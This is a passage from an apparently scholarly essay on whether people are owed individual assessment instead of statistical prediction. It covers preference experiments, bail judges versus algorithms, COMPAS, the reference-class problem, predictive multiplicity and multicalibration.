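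Some people prefer the machine. Longoni and colleagues had participants choose among providers that differed in type, accuracy and cost, and estimated how much each feature mattered to each person. Being automated lowered a provider's value by 29.78 points on average, with a standard deviation of 52.23. If these values follow a bell curve, about 28% of participants preferred the machine at the same accuracy and price. University of Arizona Health Sciences' *Would You Trust an AI Doctor?* (2023) reports a closer split, with about 52% of participants choosing a human doctor.

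In a more recent experiment, 3,000 American adults chose between imaginary visits to have a rash diagnosed. According to EndoAI (2026), the AI's performance was the strongest influence on their choices and trust. The University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* reports that a clinician's presence also made people more willing to choose the AI.

### Varying accuracy and procedure separately

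If people want a human involved only because humans catch mistakes, they should care less about human involvement when the system makes fewer mistakes. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) tested this on 1,919 American job seekers. Each saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose the system they would rather face from each pair. The systems wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants, and their other features varied randomly and independently. The table shows how much each change raised the chance that someone would choose a system.

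| Change to the hiring system | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Applicants can get a human review after rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| The system explains its decision | 12.8 |
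| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

The value of a human review hardly changed when the system made more errors, and the researchers could rule out a change of more than three percentage points. Yet a review should be worth about three times as much to applicants when errors are common. If it reverses half of all wrongful rejections, then out of 100 qualified applicants it helps 5 when the system wrongly rejects 10, and 15 when the system wrongly rejects 30. The value of human involvement didn't rise with errors either, and was if anything lower at the highest error rate.

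So job seekers don't seem to want these procedures only to correct errors. But Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt mention other possible explanations. Applicants may doubt that a review works in a system that makes many errors, or may take the offer of a review as a sign that the system performs better than its stated error rate suggests.

The results also don't show that applicants wanted individual assessment, since a human recruiter can rely on group data too. In one of the two versions with a human, the AI only makes suggestions, so the human can look at every application. In the other, the AI screens applicants first, and no human sees the ones it rejects. People preferred the first version by only three points, and this margin did not grow with the error rate. Either they cared more about having a human somewhere in the process than about having one look at their own application, or they didn't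 think through what screening meant.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt warn that their effects are not exchange rates, because they average over people with different preferences, so λ should not be calculated from the table. Involving a human had about the same effect as cutting wrongful rejections by 20 in 100. If that were an exchange rate, one human decision about a qualified applicant would be worth 0.2 errors, ten times the 0.02 at which the licensing agency in the earlier example should keep its road test.

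The average could even hide a hard constraint. In pairs where only one system involved a human, people must have chosen that system about 77% of the time to produce the average effect of 27 points. Perhaps everyone weighed human involvement against the other features and usually chose the human system, in which case most people would give up human involvement if the other features were good enough. Or perhaps 54% insisted on a human whatever the other features were, and the other 46% ignored human involvement, so that half of them chose the human system by chance (54 + 23 = 77).

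### Claimants and everyone else

Job applicants don't bear the cost when an employer hires the wrong person, so they have little reason to worry about that error. Welfare benefits involve a wider range of interests. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain, many of them benefit recipients. In two of the three experiments, participants chose between public servants and an AI program that was usually faster but wrongly rejected more claims. On average, Americans would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections to get a decision a week sooner, and Britons would accept 5 points more.

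When the program was as accurate as public servants but no faster, Britons still slightly preferred public servants. Their average answer was 45.4 on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI), which differs from the midpoint by d = 0.16. Dong and colleagues did not offer anyone a more accurate program, so the experiment doesn't show how much more accurate it would have to be to overcome this preference.

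Claimants were more reluctant than other people to let the AI decide, by about six points on the scale in both countries. Non-claimants also overestimated how willing claimants were, by 6.4 points in the American sample and 4.2 in the British one, where the researchers paid people for accurate guesses. British claimants guessed non-claimants' views almost correctly. Non-claimants who knew a claimant or had claimed other benefits didn't seem to guess any better. Most respondents in a nationally representative sample are people whose cases the system would never decide, so the average will mostly reflect their views.

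Dong and colleagues also told some British participants that claimants could seek redress if they felt the decision was unfair. Participants believed this, but the information had no clear effect on their preferences, whereas the offer of a review mattered a good deal to job seekers. One possible reason for the difference is that job seekers saw systems with and without a review side by side. The explanations that Binns and colleagues tested also mattered mainly when people could compare them. Older research described by Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt found that people thought a decision was fairer if they had a chance to speak, even when it was too late to change anything.

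### What each experiment can separate

People may object to a forecast because they dislike machines, doubt its accuracy, get a bad outcome, or object to the basis of the decision. To tell these reasons apart, researchers have to vary the factor behind each one separately.

| Experiment | Human or machine | Accuracy | Good or bad outcome | Own evidence or group data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binns and colleagues | Always a machine | Not stated | Always bad | Only the explanation varies |
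| Newman and colleagues, layoffs and promotions | Varies | Not stated | Varies | Not stated |
| Newman and colleagues, university staff | Varies | Not stated | Not stated | Always the employee's own |
| Longoni and colleagues, tailored care | Varies | Equal | Not stated | Tailored or not |
| Longoni and colleagues, better machines | Varies | Varies | Not stated | Not stated |
| Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt | Varies | Varies | Not stated | Not stated |
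| Dong and colleagues, AI or public servants | Varies | Varies | Not stated | Not stated |

The evidence is weakest in the last column. Researchers have tested human involvement thoroughly, but none of these experiments asked people to choose between a decision based on their own work and an equally accurate one based on other people's records. The experiments also provide little evidence about how people weigh different kinds of error, because the ones that state an error rate for hiring or benefits count only wrongful rejections. None of them covers school grades or prison sentences, so we can't assume that the students of 2020 shared the preferences of job seekers and patients.

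Most of the choices were also hypothetical. Newman and colleagues came closer to real life by having 213 students prepare for a video interview that the students thought might lead to job opportunities. More detail about what the evaluator would look for made a human evaluator seem fairer, but not an algorithm. The same article mentions that Google's engineers rejected algorithms for hiring and promotion even though management could show that the algorithms were as accurate as people and more efficient. Some of the engineers may have wanted to keep their say in whom to promote, which is a more likely reason than a dislike of software.

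People's actions can be as hard to interpret as their statements. Among the job seekers, 7.8% doubted the legitimacy of AI hiring but intended to apply to employers that used it. If applications held steady, an employer might wrongly conclude that nobody minded.

### How to estimate λ

A better experiment would vary who decides separately from what the decision is based on. For school grades, a teacher or a program could grade each student on either the student's own essay or the past results of similar students. Participants would see the same error rate for all four versions, with wrongly low and wrongly high grades listed separately. Participants who preferred both essay versions would be objecting to the use of other students' results, while those who preferred both teacher versions would be objecting to machines. The error rates would also have to hold for unusual students, because participants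 who expected to be exceptions could otherwise still be worried about accuracy.

The researchers could then lower the forecast's error rate until each participant accepted it. In the driving-licence example, suppose the road test misjudges 100 of the 1,000 candidates. A participant who rejects a forecast with 80 errors but accepts one with 60 would give up 1,000 assessments to avoid 40 errors, but not to avoid 20. Her λ is therefore between 0.02 (20/1,000) and 0.04 (40/1,000).

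Some participants would reject even a perfect forecast, which only shows that their λ is above 0.1. The researchers could then make the road test less accurate. If it misjudged 300 candidates and someone still preferred it to a perfect forecast, her λ would be above 0.3. Someone who never switched, however bad the road test became, would be treating assessment as a hard constraint. The researchers should report how many people do this, because including them in an average would make a refusal to trade look like a high λ.

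The answers will probably depend on people's roles. A candidate may want the chance to prove that she can drive, while a cyclist may care more about how many dangerous drivers get a licence. An official might think mainly about the cost of the examiners. Dong and colleagues' results suggest that researchers should ask each group about its own preferences instead of asking one group to guess another's. It would also help to make the choice real, for example by letting students choose whether a small prize depends on someone reading their essays or on a forecast from earlier students' results.

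## Field comparisons of statistical prediction with case-by-case judgement

Surveys can suggest how many extra mistakes people would accept to have a human decide. Since the 1950s, researchers, mainly in psychology, medicine and criminal justice, have collected evidence on whether human judgement does cause extra mistakes. Formulas usually do at least as well as people, but many of the comparisons test something narrower than replacing individual assessment with population prediction.

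### Clinicians and formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the question its usual form in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. A psychiatrist with a patient's file can make a forecast by thinking the case over or by putting the facts into a formula. Meehl found about twenty studies comparing the two methods, and the formula did at least as well in nearly all of them.

In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and clinicians in 6–16%. In the analysis most favourable to formulas, they did substantially better in about 64 studies and clinicians in about 8, with little difference in the other 64.

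These studies compare ways of combining information, not kinds of information. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* includes interviewers' ratings, test results and people's descriptions of themselves among the evidence to be combined. A driving examiner could rate a candidate's steering, use of mirrors and judgement of speed, and a formula could turn those ratings into a pass or a fail. The result would still depend on how the candidate drove. The 136 studies therefore give good reason to let a formula weigh the results of a road test, but much weaker reason to abolish the test.

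Meehl also described a case in which the clinician should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. But people who are free to overrule a formula may also do so for much weaker reasons.

### What COMPAS predicts

COMPAS, the commercial risk score in *State v. Loomis*, draws on 137 questions put to defendants after arrest. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, the questions include whether a defendant's parents have ever been to jail and how many of his friends take illegal drugs. COMPAS scores each defendant from 1 to 10, and a score of 8 or more counts as high risk.

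In tests of COMPAS, "reoffending" usually means a new arrest within two years, though police sometimes arrest innocent people and many offenders are never caught. Even a perfect forecast of arrests would not show whether a defendant committed the crime he is charged with now, or what punishment he deserves for it. On the standard view, some COMPAS questions, such as whether a defendant's parents have a criminal record, have no bearing on what he deserves, because he is not responsible for what his parents did.

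Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared COMPAS's predictions with those of 400 people recruited online. Each person read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and guessed whether each defendant would reoffend. Individuals were right 62% of the time on average. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) gives 67% for the participants' pooled answers and 65.2% for COMPAS. Since 48% of the defendants reoffended, someone who guessed "no" every time would have been right about 52% of the time.

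A formula that used only age and number of previous convictions predicted about as well as COMPAS. Farid concluded that more sophisticated software would not help because "there's no signal" left to find (Route Fifty, *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People*, 2018). The pooled volunteers and COMPAS disagreed about 308 of the 1,000 defendants, so for nearly a third of them the forecast depended on which of two similarly accurate methods a court used.

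Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, who work on risk scores, objected in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that the comparison was unfair. The volunteers saw only facts known to matter and learned after each guess whether they had been right, whereas judges have to read a great deal of irrelevant material and rarely find out what happened to the people they released.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested this objection on 645 people. When participants judged the original defendants and got immediate feedback, the result was close to the original, with people right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. The researchers then asked about violent crime, for which police rearrested only 11% of defendants. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, people who got feedback 83%, and people who got none 60%.

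A forecaster who said that nobody would be rearrested for violence would also score 89%, so Lin and colleagues checked how well each method ranked people by risk. In one set of offenders, 9% of whom returned to prison, participants read fuller descriptions that included work and drug use. The half they considered riskier contained 58% of those who returned, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The half picked by an existing risk tool contained 74%, and the half picked by the researchers' own model contained 80%.

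The extra facts improved the model's ranking but hardly improved the participants'. This is some evidence against the idea that people judge better simply by knowing more about the person. But the participants were reading paragraphs on a screen, while a probation officer can ask an offender what he meant or telephone his employer.

### Mistakes that nobody sees

Bail offers a cleaner test because the decision is supposed to rest only on prediction. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where judges must release most defendants before trial while keeping misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) low. The judges are not allowed to jail someone because he seems guilty or deserves punishment.

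Court records show when a judge releases a defendant who then fails to appear for trial, but not when she jails one who would have appeared. Researchers therefore can't directly check how an algorithm's choices would have turned out, because it would release some of the people whom judges jailed.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found a way round this in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), which used records from New York City. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, while a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. Researchers can have an algorithm pick ten of the lenient judge's 90 that it would have jailed, then check how the other 80 behaved, since the lenient judge released them all. If fewer of these 80 misbehaved than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge. The method can only test jailing more people than the lenient judge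 did, because nobody knows how the ten people that judge jailed would have behaved if released.

Kleinberg and colleagues used simulations to estimate that an algorithm could reduce misconduct by up to 24.7% without increasing the number of people jailed, or reduce the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing misconduct.

### Sixty-two bail judges

Angelova and colleagues studied whether judges who had an algorithm's advice improved on it. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm scored defendants from 1 to 6 on the risk of a new arrest and recommended jail for those who scored 6, about 16% of cases. Judges overruled 12% of its recommendations to release and more than half of its recommendations to jail.

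The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Otherwise, a judge could look like a bad forecaster only because she thinks wrongful jailing is worse than a missed court date. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved by extrapolating from similar defendants whom lenient judges had released. Without the random assignment, they could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

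In one study, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. Nearly 70% would have done better by tossing a coin to decide whom to make exceptions for. On average, overruling the algorithm raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%.

This allows a rough estimate of how many extra errors human discretion causes. Judges released 83% of defendants, or 830 in every 1,000. An extra 2.4% of 830 is about 20 people who were released and misbehaved. Since the number of releases is the same either way, the judges must also have jailed about 20 people who would have caused no trouble. That makes 40 extra errors per 1,000 decisions, if both kinds count equally. With λ defined as in the licensing example, letting these judges overrule the forecast is worthwhile only if λ is above 0.04. None of the surveys described earlier covered bail,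 so we can't say whether people would accept that many extra errors to keep human discretion.

It is also doubtful that leaving the decision to judges would give defendants much individual assessment. The judges usually made up their minds before the hearing, from a written report, without having spoken to the defendant or either lawyer. Hearings, which the defendant attended by video from jail, generally took less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions. A judge who questioned defendants properly might predict better than these judges did, but we can't tell from this study.

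### The judges who beat the algorithm

The other 10%, about six judges, made more accurate and fairer decisions than the algorithm when they overruled it. They were no more experienced than their colleagues and had similar politics, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

Information that the algorithm didn't have probably helped the better judges and misled the others. Both groups used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way. The researchers built a second algorithm that imitated judges' decisions from those facts alone. The better judges did better than their imitation, while the others did worse than theirs.

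When Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges, the better ones gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race. Court records suggest that the weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. They jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on pretrial release.

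The evidence about what these judges know is only suggestive, but it seems to fit Meehl's broken-leg example. Some people can recognise a fact that should override the formula, but far more believe they can than actually can. A court could respond by giving more discretion to the judges with good records. It could also add information about mental health and money to the algorithm, which might remove the six judges' advantage. The study appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 with the same main results.

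Advice from an algorithm may also change judges' decisions without making the judges better informed. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. One explanation is that judges risk less blame for a release that goes wrong if the algorithm recommended it. If so, their decisions would be a poorer guide to what they thought of the defendants.

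### How predictable are people's lives?

The Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, is the best-known test of how much richer data can improve a forecast. Researchers had followed more than 4,000 American families from a child's birth and recorded nearly 13,000 variables by the time the child was nine. The organisers invited teams to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. About 160 teams submitted valid entries.

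The best entries explained about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables. Explaining 20% of the variation makes the typical error about 11% smaller than predicting the average for every child would (since √0.8 is about 0.89).

No caseworkers competed, so the Challenge doesn't show that people would have done better. But a weak forecast gives an institution little reason to stop assessing people individually. If the licensing agency's forecast misjudged 95 candidates instead of 80, compared with 100 for the road test, a λ just over 0.005 would be enough to keep the test.

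Since 2012, Wisconsin has run an early warning system that uses more than 40 facts about pupils and their schools to score each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) found that nearly 97% of pupils rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those rated high-risk. The scores sort pupils well, but anyone who treated the high-risk pupils as future dropouts would be wrong about most of them.

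The researchers then asked whether the system needed facts about individual pupils. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as budgets and average test scores. They tested both on about 40,000 pupils and looked at the 11% each model ranked as most at risk, the same share that the state labels high-risk. Of the pupils picked by the full model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those picked by the school-level model.

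Perdomo and colleagues argue that this difference doesn't matter for deciding whom to help. They assume that help raises the chance of graduating by the same amount for every pupil who isn't already almost certain to graduate. The table applies this assumption to the 4,400 pupils each model would pick, using an increase of five percentage points. The last row instead uses an invented assumption, that help enables one in eight of the pupils who would otherwise miss graduation to graduate.

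| | Full model | Schools and districts only |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils picked | 4,400 | 4,400 |
| Would not graduate on time without help | 1,716 | 1,408 |
| Extra graduates if help adds 5 points for everyone | 220 | 220 |
| Extra graduates if help rescues one in eight | 215 | 176 |

Individual data are therefore no use under the first assumption and fairly useful under the second. Either assumption may hold for tutoring and counselling. Perdomo and colleagues also note that the pupils the school-level model selected had better attendance and test scores, so they might respond better to help.

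They also tried to measure whether the existing system had worked. The state labels pupils by whether their scores fall above or below a cut-off. Pupils just on either side of it are nearly alike, so a difference in their graduation rates is probably due to the label. The high-risk label seemed to raise graduation by about 5 points, but the plausible range ran from a 2-point fall to a 12-point rise. In the final version of the study, published in June 2025, Perdomo and colleagues also could not rule out that the system had no benefit.

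Wisconsin's school-level model uses the record of other pupils at the same school, the same sort of evidence that caused such anger in England in 2020. But a pupil who gets extra tutoring because her school has a poor record has much less to complain about than one who gets a B for the same reason, since the tutoring isn't a judgement of her work. The state could even give the money to schools without selecting individual pupils, and The Markup (2023) quotes Perdomo as saying that school-level prediction offers a "much more actionable" way to improve graduation. He and his colleagues warn that the results depend on how segregated Wisconsin is and may not hold in a place like New York City.

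### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can also be accurate because of what officials do with it. In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin discuss unemployment offices that predict who will be out of work for a long time. In Swiss records, the people at highest risk were less likely to get the most effective training, although they stood to gain most from it. If caseworkers refuse training to people with high risk scores because they expect it to be wasted, many of those people will stay unemployed and the scores will look accurate.

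Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that accurate predictions of this kind can always be made efficiently, however strongly they affect events. He also showed that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. Zezulka and Genin would rather have officials predict what would happen to a person with and without training, so that they could use the forecast to help a jobseeker instead of giving up on him. This would change what officials predict, but they would still rely on data about other people.

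### The case against predictive optimization

*Against Predictive Optimization*, the review that supplied the West Dakota example, makes the broadest case against basing decisions about people on such forecasts. Wang and colleagues argue that we should presume these systems illegitimate until their developers show otherwise. They make seven criticisms and find at least partial evidence for all seven in each of eight real systems.

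Two of the criticisms, already mentioned, are that the target may not match what people care about and that accuracy may differ between groups. A third is that social outcomes are hard to predict, with or without machine learning. A fourth is that models are often used on people unlike those in their training data. One bail tool drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 places, but Wang and colleagues report that in some of the places using it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those data. The tool's thresholds therefore led to too many people being jailed.

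The remaining three would apply even to an accurate model. First, an accurate prediction may still lead to a bad decision. For example, a judge might set high bail for a risky defendant and so make him more likely to reoffend. Second, people need a way to contest decisions, and providing one uses up much of the money that automation was meant to save. Third, people may change their behaviour in response to the model. A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have favoured patients likely to live longest after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of getting one, which would have given people with kidney disease a reason not to look after themselves.

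One of the two main replies from defenders of prediction is that some decisions need only a forecast. A person deciding whether to carry an umbrella only has to know whether it will rain, since the umbrella won't affect the weather. Kleinberg and other colleagues argued in 2015 that many policy problems are like this. Wang and colleagues answer that they have not found a real example, because officials nearly always also need to know what their intervention will do.

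The other reply is that the alternatives are bad too. Wang and colleagues describe human judgement as noisy, costly and biased, and cite Johnson and Zhang on how crude official rules can be. A welfare office may give priority to veterans because they have effective lobbyists, and never check whether the rule helps those in most need. The bail results strengthen this reply, because the system had many of the features that Wang and colleagues criticise, and most judges still made its results worse. Their presumption against prediction is hard to defend as a general rule if the alternative is a five-minute hearing before a judge who does worse than chance, but easier to defend if the alternative is a simple published formula. Wang and colleagues note that well-designed formulas simple enough to work out by hand are often about as accurate as machine learning, and the two-variable rival to COMPAS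 is an example.

The debate has since moved towards testing what happens after an institution adopts a forecast. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include all four from the review, describes mixed results. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advice based on students' data raised graduation by 7 percentage points. A widely used hospital model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed 67% of the patients who had it while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

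Most of the review is about whether prediction delivers what its developers promise. It argues that predictive optimization "fails on its own terms", so someone could accept all seven criticisms without believing that anybody has a right to individual assessment. Someone who does believe in that right would still have an objection even if a developer answered all seven.

### Decisions with nothing to check against

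Every comparison in this literature needs a later event to check predictions against, such as an arrest, a missed court date or a diploma. Angelova and colleagues could score bail decisions because the law gives judges a single, measurable aim. They note that this would be much harder for sentencing or college admissions, where decision-makers may have several aims.

If the aim is to give people what they deserve, no later event can show whether a decision achieved it. Researchers could compare judges' sentences with a formula's by counting the rearrests under each, but this would only show which was better at preventing crime. A burglar who never steals again may still have received too harsh a sentence. Similarly, a student's exam results at university can show that her school grade was a good forecast, but not that her essay deserved that grade.

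Evidence of accuracy still matters to someone who believes that people are owed individual assessment, because it shows how much harm would result from providing it. In bail decisions, that harm falls on crime victims and on people jailed needlessly. But the evidence can't establish that individual assessment is owed, even when humans predict better than the algorithm. The six judges who beat the algorithm give their city a good reason to let them overrule it, but the city would lose that reason if next year's algorithm beat them. Someone who thinks that defendants are owed a hearing would still want those six judges to hold hearings and ask questions, and would want the same from the other 56.

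## Mathematical results on what a score says about one person

Field comparisons show how often a method is right across thousands of people. Someone who loses her driving licence because of her score will want to know what can be inferred about her from it, and the method's good average record isn't enough to answer that.

Suppose the licensing agency has records of 400 new drivers. It has sorted them into four groups of 100 using two yes-or-no facts, X and Z, and it knows how many in each group drove dangerously in their first year. It refuses a licence to anyone whose risk is above 40%. Nora, a new candidate, has X but not Z.

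| Group | Dangerous drivers per 100 | Score from X alone | Score from Z alone | Score from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0, Z = 0 | 10 | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| X = 0, Z = 1 | 50 | 30% | 60% | 50% |
| X = 1, Z = 0 (Nora) | 30 | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| X = 1, Z = 1 | 70 | 50% | 60% | 70% |

Of the 200 drivers with X, 100 drove dangerously, so Nora's risk based on X alone is 50%. Of the 200 without Z, 40 did, so her risk based on Z alone is 20%. Based on both facts, her risk is 30%. The agency will refuse her if it uses X alone and license her if it uses Z alone or both.

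All three scores are *calibrated*, which means that among people who get a given score, the share with the outcome equals that score. For example, half of the people with a score of 50% from X drove dangerously. A score of 40% for everyone would also be calibrated, since 160 of the 400 drove dangerously, but it couldn't tell drivers apart.

The scores do differ in accuracy. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the prediction and what happened (1 for dangerous driving, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. It is 0.24 if everyone is given a 40% risk, 0.23 using X alone, 0.20 using Z alone and 0.19 using both. The agency should therefore use both facts, but recording a third fact, W, could change Nora's result again. Suppose 50 of the 100 people in her group have W, and 28 of them drove dangerously, compared with 2 of the 50 without it. If Nora has W, her risk is 56% and the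 agency refuses her again.

### The reference-class problem

A *reference class* is the group of similar people used to estimate a probability for one person. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach pointed out in 1949 that one event belongs to many such classes, which can give different probabilities. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* describes his advice to use the narrowest class for which suitable statistics exist.

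This works for Nora if the agency has counted drivers by both facts. If it has only one table for X and another for Z, neither class contains the other. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) formally states the problem this way. The two tables show 40 dangerous drivers among the people without Z, but anywhere from none to all of them could be in Nora's group, so her group's rate could be anything from 0% to 40%.

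In *On Individual Risk* (2014), the statistician Philip Dawid sees no reason why the figures should converge as more facts are added. He uses the example of a man called Sam who wants to know his risk of dying within a year. Dawid also sees little chance of checking whether the figures converge, because the more facts the matching uses, the fewer people match Sam, until only Sam is left.

Outcomes also don't show how risk is distributed within a group. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) explains that a group's risk is the average of its members' risks. The 30% in Nora's group could mean that each of the 100 drivers had a 30% risk, or that 30 were certain to drive dangerously and 70 were certain not to. Each driver's first year happens only once, so the records would look the same in either case.

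Dawid then tries starting with forecasts for individuals and testing them against groups. In a place where it rains every second day, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated overall, but fails if someone checks only the odd-numbered days. The strictest version of the test checks every subset of days that anyone could pick out using the information the forecaster had. Dawid reports that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass, their forecasts must converge as the cases accumulate.

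Unfortunately, we can conclude little about Nora from this. A forecaster could change the forecasts for any finite number of people and still pass, because the test applies only in the long run. No method is guaranteed to pass, either. The result holds only for a given set of information, so a forecaster who knows about W can properly give Nora 56% while one who doesn't gives her 30%. Dawid concludes that objective individual risks do not exist, though he would still put some trust in a forecaster whose past forecasts had passed good tests.

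*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) treats probabilities as things people construct with models, and argues that the reference-class problem isn't really a problem. Even if this is right philosophically, the agency still has to choose a model, and Nora's licence depends on which one it chooses.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

The agency could at least reject the score from X alone because it is less accurate. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, studied cases where accuracy doesn't help choose between models. They define *predictive multiplicity* as the existence of models that perform almost equally well but make conflicting predictions about particular people.

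Their simplest example has 100 people in four groups of 25, one for each combination of two features. Everyone with exactly one of the features has the outcome, and nobody else does. A rule that adds up points for each feature and compares the total with a cut-off can't separate these people from everyone else. The best such rules each get one whole group wrong and the other 75 people right. There are four of these rules, one for each group, so each of the 100 people is an exception to one of them.

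Marx and colleagues measure the problem in two ways. *Ambiguity* is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model. *Discrepancy* is the largest share whose predictions would change if the developer switched to a single competing model. In the example, ambiguity is 100% and discrepancy is 50%.

More accurate models leave less room for discrepancy. Two yes-or-no predictions about the same person can conflict only if one of them is wrong. So if the chosen model is wrong about a share R of people, and a competitor about at most R + ε, they can disagree about at most 2R + ε of people. In data on rearrests from the COMPAS debate, the best model of the kind tested was wrong about 32.7% of people. For competitors up to one percentage point worse, the formula allows a discrepancy of up to 66.4%. The actual discrepancy was 17%, but ambiguity was 44%. Across eight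 sets of American criminal justice data, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

Ambiguity differs by race, but the pattern varies between studies. When Marx and colleagues studied predictions of rearrest for violent crime, ambiguity was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), which extends the measures to risk scores, reports ambiguity in rearrest predictions of 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people.

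*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses other researchers' phrase "crisis of justifiability" to describe the problem a lender faces when it refuses a loan that an equally accurate model would have approved. Ofqual had a similar problem when its two filters for exceptional students mostly selected different students.

More recent evidence from Catalonia looks reassuring. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examines RisCanvi, which Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that people will reoffend after release. Singh and Castillo built 78 models with similar accuracy and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed about a person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. Most disagreements were about people close to the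 cut-off.

These results are closer to the American ones than they look. If all 78 models agree about 70% of people, ambiguity is about 30%, well within the American range. The true figure may be higher, because the 78 models are only a sample of the possible ones. On the COMPAS data, Marx and colleagues found an ambiguity of 10% with a sample of 1,100 models and 44% with an exhaustive search.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the 78 models assigns, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. Compared with the average of ten single models, this reduced false alarms from 43.0% to 27.8% of those who did not reoffend, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0% to 31.1%. Since 29% of the 1,881 people reoffended, that is about 203 fewer false alarms and 77 more misses. The policy is therefore an improvement unless a miss is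 more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Using the lowest score settles the models' disagreement through a choice about how to weigh errors, and does not reveal anyone's true risk.

### Stricter tests for a score

Nora could complain that the score from X alone is wrong about people like her. It averages 40% for drivers without Z, though only 20% of them drove dangerously. *Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, would rule this out by requiring a score to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list.

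If the list contains the people with and without X and the people with and without Z, the scores from X alone and from Z alone fail. The score from both facts passes, but so does the score that adds W, which gives Nora 56% instead of 30%. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) explains that multicalibrated models can still disagree widely about individuals. A score that passed for every possible group, including groups of one, would have to match the true individual probabilities, but learning it would take many observations of every possible kind of person.

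*Outcome indistinguishability*, from Dwork and colleagues in 2021, extends the idea. It compares two sets of records, one with the real outcomes and one with outcomes drawn at random using the model's probabilities. The model passes if no test on an agreed list can distinguish the two sets. Some tests use only data about the people and their outcomes, while stronger ones also use the predictions or even details of how the model works. The score based on X and Z would fail a test that used W.

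Ordinary calibration is also fragile, and *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), a survey of the field, says the classic notion needs rethinking, partly to make it more robust. Suppose the agency adds 0.1 percentage points to the score from X for people with Z and subtracts 0.1 for people without it. Nora's score falls from 50% to 49.9%. Only her group now has that score, and 30% of them drove dangerously, so a score that was perfectly calibrated is now wrong by almost 20 points.

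### Making two models agree

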